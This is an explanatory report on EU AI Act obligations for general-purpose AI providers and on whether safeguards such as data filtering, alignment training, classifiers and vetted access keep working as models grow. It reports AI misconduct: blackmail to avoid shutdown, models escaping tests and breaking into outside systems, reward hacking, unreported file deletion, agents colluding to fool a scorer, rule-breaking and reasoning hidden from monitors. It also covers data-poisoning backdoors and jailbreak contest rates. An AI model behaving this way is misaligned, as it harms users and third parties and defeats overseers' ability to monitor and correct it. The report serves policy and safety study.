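# The practical challenges general-purpose AI providers face in mitigating risk as their models grow

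## What must a provider of a general-purpose model do about risk, and who checks?

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The best-known examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People can misuse such models, for instance to write malicious software. The models sometimes act in ways their developers did not intend, and they can reproduce text or images that belong to someone else. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, makes the provider responsible for reducing these risks. The provider is the company or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

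Much of the work of mitigating risk is technical. Safeguards (technical measures that lower a model's risk) must keep working as models become more capable, at a cost the provider can afford. Copyright law covers much of the material that models are trained on, but it remains unsettled on points that matter a great deal to providers. When an author wants a provider to remove a work from a model, or to disclose that it used the work, the two sides have no agreed body to resolve the matter.

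### Models, parameters and training compute

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. The result depends on billions of numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, a computer compares the model's prediction at each point in the training data with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. A large model's training data contain trillions of tokens, mostly from web pages, books and computer code. A shorter second stage trains the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

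Developers have to test a finished model to find out what it can do, because they don't write its abilities in by hand. They sometimes miss things in testing. A model may be able to recite some of its training data, but its parameters don't store documents as separate entries that an engineer could delete.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb for language models is

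C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the computer works out how to adjust it. A model with 10 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 6 × 10^23 operations. With 200 billion parameters and the same data, the figure is about 1.2 × 10^25. Developers keep paying for more because of what researchers call scaling laws. As the law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains, more data, more compute and more parameters go together with better performance in a fairly systematic way, though experts disagree about how long this will last.

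The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently handle a wide range of distinct tasks and fit into many different downstream systems. This breadth is hard to measure, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, added a rough test based on compute. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission's guidelines cover models that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language. A model that only plays chess does not count, no matter how much compute was used to train it.

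### Duties for all providers, and extra duties for a few

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation that includes details of the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data, compute and energy use. It must give this documentation on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers. It must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including the rule that lets rightsholders opt their works out of text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of its training content, with entries for public and private datasets, scraped web pages, user data and synthetic data, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets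 out.

Providers that release a model's parameters under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

In the Act, systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most capable models. Examples include harm to public health, public security or fundamental rights that can spread across the many products built on one model. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the guidelines' threshold for general-purpose models. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. A model below the threshold can also qualify if it has a significant impact on the EU market for other reasons,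 according to the Commission's questions and answers on the Act.

Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The provider must assess and mitigate the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

Every provider, from OpenAI to a start-up with a modest language model, must have a copyright policy. Article 55 imposes systemic-risk duties on only a few providers, and it does not oblige the start-up to find out whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

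### The Code of Practice

The Act states most of these duties in a sentence or two, and the Code of Practice gives the detail. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Providers that sign can use the Code to show that they meet their duties, while others have to show this some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral were among the first signatories. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the part on safety and security.

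The transparency chapter, one of three in the Code, applies to all providers and consists mostly of a form for the technical documentation. The public sees little of this information because authorities that receive the form must keep its contents confidential. The European Commission specifically mentions trade secrets and intellectual property.

The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It asks the provider to write down in advance how it will judge risk, then to identify the risks of each model, test for them, decide whether they are acceptable, reduce them where they are not, and report all this to the AI Office. Providers must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. Measure 5.1 of this chapter gives examples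 of the safeguards a provider might use:

- filtering and cleaning the training data
- monitoring and filtering what goes into the model and what comes out
- changing the model's behaviour, for example by training it to refuse certain requests
- giving access in stages, for example to vetted users first
- offering tools with which other companies can reduce the risk
- techniques that give quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour
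- techniques for making groups of AI agents safe, such as identifiers for models and incident monitoring
- newer methods, such as making a model's written reasoning a reliable guide to what it is doing

A provider may pick the items on this list that suit its model, so long as the result is "appropriate" and robust enough against people who try to defeat it. The measure doesn't specify a maximum acceptable failure rate. In practice, the provider first judges what is good enough, using criteria it wrote itself, and the AI Office may disagree later.

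The copyright chapter, again for all providers, has five measures:

- adopt a copyright policy, keep it up to date and make someone responsible for it
- when collecting material from the web, copy only what is lawfully accessible, which rules out breaking through paywalls
- find and obey machine-readable opt-outs, such as the robots.txt file in which a website's owner tells crawlers what to leave alone
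- reduce the risk that the model's outputs infringe copyright
- name a contact person for rightsholders and accept their complaints

The fourth of these is effectively a technical safeguard. A filter that stops a model from reproducing a novel works much like one that stops it from giving instructions for a nerve agent, and it can fail in similar ways.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce them until 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring those models into compliance. The Act's separate rules on high-risk AI systems, in fields such as employment, have been delayed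 until December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

The AI Office's powers escalate from asking a provider for information and documents, to demanding access to a model in order to evaluate it, to requiring the provider to reduce a risk. An implementing regulation from the European Commission provides for access through programming interfaces or to source code, and for outside experts to do the evaluation on the Commission's behalf. Under Article 101, the Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. Below €500 million of turnover,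 the maximum is €15 million, so it is a larger share of turnover for a small provider than for a large one. Refusing to answer a request for information is itself an offence, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the Office, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. He says the requests are written on the assumption that providers have used the time to prepare. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received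 a request. According to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), a Commission spokesman described the questions as mostly about safety and copyright.

Recent incidents partly explain the timing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. On 11 September the same spokesman told reporters that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

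In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further requests, asking how many incidents there were, where these affected the EU, and what the companies have changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also wants to know about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations of both companies may open in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. A case would test the limits of the Act's exemption for research, because both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether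 the Act covers such failures.

The AI Office has the power to investigate what providers report, and it now has channels for complaints and whistleblowers, but it has to choose what to investigate. The enforcement team that the Commission presented at the end of July had 38 people, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the advocacy group Pour Demain, which judged the Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain was also behind an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, which Uuk summarises. The signatories object that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.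 They are campaigners, but they are right that these duties rely largely on self-reporting. A provider estimates its own compute, writes its own risk criteria, runs or commissions its own tests and reports the results.

### What respondents told the AI Office in 2024

Before any of this was in force, the European AI Office asked the public what the Code of Practice should contain. Its background paper, *Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), opened a consultation that ran until 18 September 2024. The European Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024) puts the number of submissions at almost 430. Question 21 asked respondents to describe, in up to 700 characters, the greatest challenges a provider could face in implementing technical measures against risk. The AI Office promised to report the results only in aggregate and to quote nobody, but several respondents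 published their replies online, and these show how differently people read the question.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2024), a data policy think tank with corporate backing, describes several challenges for providers. A provider has to manage risk across all of a model's many uses. Continuous monitoring and updating take substantial resources, which could burden small companies and hinder innovation. Models develop unplanned abilities, and the provider may not see or control all the consequences. Data governance is hard, and the rules keep changing. On this view, providers know roughly what they should do but lack the resources, visibility or legal certainty to do it.

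Others left the question blank. *Future-Proof AI Act* (2024) is the Society of Audiovisual Authors' reply on behalf of bodies that manage the rights of more than 167,000 European screenwriters and directors, and its written answers are about copyright. The society wanted providers to take out collective licences and name the websites they had scraped. It also reported that AI companies seemed uninterested in negotiating, even after rightsholders' organisations had written to them. Homo Digitalis (2024), a Greek digital rights group, also skipped the question, but argued elsewhere in its reply that providers should publish their risk assessments because internal ones can easily become a "performative check box exercise".

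In its reply, *Future-Proof AI Act* (2024), the Actuarial Association of Europe identifies overconfidence in mitigation techniques as the greatest challenge. It says people commonly underestimate how severe a risk is. Providers should therefore monitor whether their measures work as intended and stress-test them under realistic scenarios that others can challenge. The association adds that business goals can influence which ethical problems a company notices and how it resolves them.

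The actuaries also disagreed with CIPL about small companies, or at least had a different emphasis. CIPL wanted support for firms with few resources, while the actuaries wanted measures in proportion to the potential harm, whatever the provider's size, because lighter rules for small firms would reward staying small.

Four replies out of almost 430 cannot show how common each view was. The actuaries also wrote as likely users of these models rather than as developers, and they offered no data. Still, more money or clearer rules would ease most of the challenges CIPL lists, but neither would do much to help a provider that wrongly believes its safeguards work.

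## Do technical safeguards keep working as models grow?

Suppose people send a model one million requests a year for help with something harmful. Its safeguards miss 1% of them, and each miss causes €100 of harm on average. The expected harm for the year is

expected harm = requests × miss rate × harm per miss

which comes to 1,000,000 × 0.01 × €100, or €1 million. The provider then releases a more capable successor. Ten times as many harmful requests arrive because the product is more popular, and each miss does ten times as much harm because the model's help is worth more to whoever asked for it. With the same safeguards, the expected harm is now €100 million. To get back to €1 million, the provider has to cut the miss rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

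The figures are invented and the formula is crude. A few rare disasters may account for most of the harm, in which case an average is not very informative. The factors also affect one another, since someone who finds a way around a safeguard may tell others. But the formula makes it easier to see which factor each safeguard reduces. Filtering the training data mainly lowers the harm per miss, because a model that lacks dangerous knowledge can reveal less of it. Alignment training and screening lower the miss rate, and restricting access lowers the number of harmful requests. The formula also applies when a model misbehaves without being asked to, if tasks are counted instead of requests.

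For hacking, there is good evidence that the harm from each safeguard failure is rising. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called Zero Energy without deliberately planting a route into it. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), three OpenAI models tried to break in with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last run, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The results show that a safeguard failure now gives an attacker help that the older model could not provide, though they don't show how often safeguards fail in public use.

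### Size and capability

Models often become more capable as their number of parameters grows, but they can also become more capable without growing. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the second stage of training. Most of the extra training was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success.

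Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, uses the same base (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On Moonshot's test of how well models exploit real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, while a version of K3.1 Pro trained without special precautions solved 90.5% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A provider that reviewed its safeguards only when it built a larger model would have missed this jump.

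Researchers can measure the effect of model size alone by training small and large models with the same recipe. Commercial models also differ in data and safety training, so comparing them shows how well each provider's whole approach works but can't isolate the effect of size.

### Filtering the training data

To filter training data, a provider first decides what the model should not know, for example how to make a virus more dangerous. Software then flags training documents that contain related terms. A small classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, scores each flagged document, and the provider discards those that score above some threshold. Setting the threshold too low removes a lot of ordinary biology as well, while setting it too high lets dangerous documents through. Ideally the provider also trains an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered data to measure what the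 filter changed.

O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with and without documents on dangerous biology, then used further training to try to restore the missing knowledge. The models trained without those documents resisted this tampering better than models that had learned the material and then been trained to withhold it. That matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can train it further and may undo its refusals. Filtering the training data doesn't help much when the user supplies the missing information or the model can look it up with a search tool. This weakness probably grows as models get better at using what they read.

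Moonshot applied the same idea to a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a different kind of danger. It found that the model's hacking ability had grown steadily during post-training, although nobody had tried to teach it. Maier says the company traced the ability to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks. A test of hacking ability used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on, and allowed three attempts at each task. The filtered model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for the unfiltered version.

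If harm rises in proportion to the tasks solved, which is a simplification, the filter cut the harm per miss by about a tenth. Over the same period, better training made the released model about 2.4 times as effective as K3. Moonshot argues that the release doesn't extend what attackers can already do, because closed models that have been public for at least three months remain ahead. It also reports that the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored higher, at 85.7%. This is a reasonable argument about the added harm of one release, but it is less reassuring about the general trend, because each developer can make the same argument by pointing to the others' models.

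Filtering probably did so little here because hacking is close to ordinary programming. A model that understands complicated code and can find its bugs already has most of the skills hacking requires. Dangerous biology depends more on specific facts and laboratory methods, which a model is less likely to work out from general text. So as models grow, filtering should keep working longer for such facts than for skills that a capable model can piece together, though nobody has shown how far this holds at the largest scale.

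Filters must also deal with data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to create a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents compromised all of them to a similar degree, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned the later fine-tuning stage. These results contradict the earlier assumption that an attacker had to control some percentage of the data, which would have made larger models safer.

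If each poisoned document is 1,000 tokens long, 250 of them make up about 1 in 24,000 tokens of the smallest dataset and 1 in a million of the largest. The attacker's work stays the same while the provider has to search far more text. A filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents would still miss 250 if the attacker planted 25,000. Kimi K3 is about 200 times larger than the largest model in these experiments, so the number of documents an attacker needs may not stay constant up to the size of today's models. But nothing in the experiments suggests that size alone will protect them.

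### Alignment training

Unlike filtering, which changes what a model knows, alignment training changes how the model uses its knowledge. It usually has two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations in which an assistant helps with ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to give responses that a scoring system rates highly. No provider can cover every situation this way, so the safeguard depends on the model generalising good behaviour to situations that the examples left out.

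Safety training can fail when models are used in situations it didn't cover. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in fictional tests where an engineer was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced the problem mainly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat. That training had been good enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but not for agents, which use tools such as email and act on their own.

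The researchers then compared several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, measuring how often it misbehaved in three tests that gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it first on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in situations much like the tests reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's responses also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it reached about 1%.

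In a different dataset, the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, and never has to resist a temptation itself. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like examples. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated assessment. Training on test-like examples improved the test scores without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider that risky because it makes problems harder to detect without removing them.

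Anthropic also tried training on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, together with fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% in one experiment, and in other runs the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models can go through identical alignment training and still end up with different values, depending on which documents about intended behaviour they saw beforehand. This gives providers another way to improve generalisation, but a training method that works on one model may not work on another.

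Cutting misbehaviour from 22% to 1% is a large improvement, but it is well short of the hundredfold cut in the worked example and came from tests on older, mid-sized and small models. Kutasov and colleagues say they applied the methods to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, but have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. They don't claim that the methods prevent reward hacking (cheating on a task to pass an automated check).

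Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, sounded less hopeful seven months later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that the right data can produce good generalisation, while their failed remedies show how easily a provider can fall short of it. Lindsey's statement is a general judgement, not an experimental result, but it reflects experience with newer models, including real incidents in which they attacked outside systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. For now, it is the better guide to what a provider should expect by default.

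### Cheating rates across current models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, allows comparison across developers. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the tracker's reward hacking test puts agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in shared file storage. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The table gives the reward hacking rates from Gray Swan and Faisal.

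| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

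The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in the table mean little. But the highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest, a gap much too large to be noise. Where the table includes both newer and older models from the same developer, the newer ones cheated less. Cheating evidently doesn't have to increase with capability, at least when one agent works alone on tasks like these.

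Agents increasingly work in groups, where cheating rates can be quite different from those of agents working alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate submit a cheat that was accepted, and 34% cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

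The cheating also carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem where they could see no submissions from others, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. A provider that measures its miss rate on single agents may therefore badly underestimate the rate for a team. In the worked example, more traffic left the miss rate unchanged, but adding agents that can see one another's work can raise the miss rate as well as the traffic.

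Something similar happened outside a controlled study when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Faisal reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They were looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

### Are more capable models easier to align?

There is a decent case that technical safeguards keep working as models grow. A stronger model understands instructions better, including vague and conflicting ones, so it should make fewer harmful mistakes. It can also help write its own safety training data. Claude rewrote the draft responses in Anthropic's successful advice dataset to fit the company's principles. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. They expect that newer models could produce such data in fewer steps.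 The low cheating rates Gray Swan reported for the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models also support this view.

The usual reply is that a model can understand a rule and still break it. AISI reviewed how leading models behaved in its hacking exercises, which had explicit rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about forbidden actions and then carrying them out anyway. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Better comprehension would not have helped in either case, because both models already understood the rules.

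AISI used another language model to read each model's reasoning and actions and flag rule-breaking. Because this monitor can miss cases, AISI treats its results as lower bounds. The institute also warns that the consequences could grow even if the cheating rate stays the same, because more capable models may find cheats that are harder to detect and more damaging. A falling rate in a test might also mean that models have learned to recognise tests, a problem that affects all the evidence in this area.

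On balance, capability seems to make alignment easier for a provider that works hard at it, but capability alone isn't enough. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of OpenAI's two models, cheated almost as rarely as Astra, which suggests that how a developer trains its models matters more than how strong they are. The optimistic case also rests only on how often models misbehave, not on how much harm they do. If a stronger model misbehaves half as often but does ten times the damage when it does, the expected harm is five times as high.

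### Screening inputs and outputs

Screening adds separate checks to the model's inputs and outputs. One classifier estimates how likely a request is to be harmful, and the system then allows it, blocks it, or sends doubtful cases to a slower, more careful check. A second classifier reads the response as the model writes it and can stop it partway. For agents, the checks may also cover the tools they use and the web pages they read, since those can contain hidden instructions. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also wrongly refuses more legitimate users.

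A provider can improve its classifiers without retraining the main model, so screening can in principle keep pace with capability. Large public contests give some idea of whether it has in practice. AISI and Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long contest in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to do harmful things and succeeded about 62,000 times, or 3.4% of the time. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts on 26 models succeeded, or 2.8%. The tasks and models differed and the attackers may have improved, so the fall doesn't prove that safeguards got better. Both figures also count any success, whether the model's own refusal or an outer check failed. Still, safeguards were about as effective per attempt after a year and a half in which models became much more capable, which isn't enough by the arithmetic of the worked example.

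The averages hide large differences between models. In the 2026 contest, attackers succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan separately tested safeguards against weapons misuse. Attempts to break GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards succeeded 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. But Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in outside material, so a model's resistance to one kind of attack doesn't guarantee that it will resist others.

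These rates look low, but attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt to break a safeguard has an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance to 1%, the provider would need to lower the success rate to about 0.02% per attempt. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from failure and some requests may never get through. A provider can also suspend accounts that keep trying, which may help more than a slightly better classifier.

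Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of trouble. This screening works only if the important reasoning appears in the text, and it has become weaker as two developers' models have grown more capable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's researchers are working on monitors that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it works. These monitors don't depend on what the model writes, but it isn't yet clear how well they will work at scale.

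Screening is also of little use once a provider releases the model's parameters, because whoever runs the model decides whether to keep the checks. Built-in refusals may not make up for the lost screening. The UK and US government institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its successor came out and found that it helped with hacking without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot's data filtering has only a modest effect, but it matters because it is one of the few safeguards that stay with a downloaded model.

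### Staged and vetted access

A provider can also limit who uses a model. It may start with its own staff and a few outside testers, move on to organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked, and open the model to everyone only if the earlier stages go well. It can also permanently restrict certain abilities to vetted users. For example, AISI could test the GPT-6 models with cyber safeguards switched off, an option the public did not have.

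Identity checks should hold up better than refusals or classifiers as models become more capable, because they don't have to judge each request. They still depend on verifying people accurately, which gets harder as access expands from a dozen organisations to thousands of companies with their own employees and contractors. Attackers may also steal accounts, and that risk rises with the value of what an account unlocks.

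Restrictions also hinder defenders. Moonshot argues that open access helps people such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Such teams may never get onto a provider's list of vetted users. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a technique, studied by researchers working with the company, that confines knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses to separate modules inside a model. A provider can then switch these modules on or off. A vetted hospital laboratory could get the biology module while the public version runs without it. If the separation holds in large models, this would combine the benefits of filtering with those of vetted access.

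The protection lasts only until someone else offers the same ability to everyone. Moonshot's rule for K3.1 Pro was to keep it less capable than closed models that had been public for at least three months, so by that standard an open model could match them fairly soon. Once the parameters are public, the provider can't return to an earlier stage of release.

Vetting users doesn't stop a model from misbehaving on its own, either. In the July incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic were running the models themselves.

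## What do safeguards cost, and can every provider bear them?

Filtering takes extra compute during training. Screening takes extra compute on every request and sometimes delays the response. It also blocks some legitimate questions, and skilled staff have to build and maintain both safeguards. Much of the published evidence on these burdens comes from Anthropic, a large and well-funded company, so it better reflects what safeguards cost at their most efficient than what a typical provider pays.

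### Extra compute in training

Data filtering takes little compute compared with training. *Deep Ignorance* started with a keyword search, which cleared more than 90% of documents using almost no compute. A classifier then checked the rest, using an estimated 0.83% of the compute needed to train the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. The strictest filter discarded over 8% of the documents, but the researchers saw no loss of abilities unrelated to the filtered material.

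These models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D puts their training compute at about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, below the Commission's rough threshold for a general-purpose model. Filtering's share of compute should fall for larger models, because the compute for filtering depends only on the amount of text, while the compute for training also depends on the number of parameters. With the same text and filter, a model ten times larger would reduce the share to about 0.08%. A provider might well use the difference for a better classifier.

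Measuring the filter's effect can cost far more than the filter, because it requires training a second model on the unfiltered data, which doubles the training cost. That is affordable for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, but a provider of a very large model will probably run the comparison on small models and hope the results hold for the large one.

### Extra compute and delay on each request

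Anthropic's first classifier safeguards, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. A provider that spends €100 million a year answering requests would pay another €23.7 million. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the overhead of the 2026 version at roughly 1%, or €1 million for the same provider.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how they reduced the computation their safeguards need. They first had one classifier read each reply together with the request that prompted it, which made disguised answers easier to spot but required more computation. They then put a simpler check in front, so that the classifier saw only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model computes anyway.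 For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate screening model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic on to the classifier.

| System | Compute, relative to the older design | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate checks on input and output | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
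| One classifier reads request and reply together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the older safeguard's cost, not of the model's. A serious breach is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. Testers found one in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, and would have found three or four at the older design's rate. These numbers are too small to prove that the cheaper final system is stronger, but there is no sign that it is weaker.

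Cunningham and colleagues measure compute but not how long users wait. In general, a check that runs while the model is generating its reply adds little delay, but one that has to finish before the first word appears adds its full running time to every reply.

### Useful requests refused

A screen that wrongly refuses 0.4% of 100 million daily requests turns away 400,000 a day. That rate is close to the 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals that Anthropic reported in 2025. Anthropic's figure is uncertain because it reflects only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, and the company said it was not statistically significant. The 2026 system refused 0.05% of real traffic, which would be 50,000 requests a day at the same volume. Most of that improvement didn't come from the new design, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design already refused only 0.073%.

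When harmful requests are rare, even a screen with a low error rate refuses mostly harmless ones. Suppose 10,000 of the 100 million requests are harmful and the screen catches 99% of them. If it also blocks 400,000 harmless requests, only about 1 refusal in 40 is justified. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, about 1 in 6 is justified.

Those rates are for screens that detect only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Broader screens flag much more. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards covered hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. On average, they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes justified interventions, as The Hacker News (2026) points out, so it is an upper limit on the disruption to harmless users. The system passed flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude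 Opus 4.8, which is a smaller loss to the user than a refusal.

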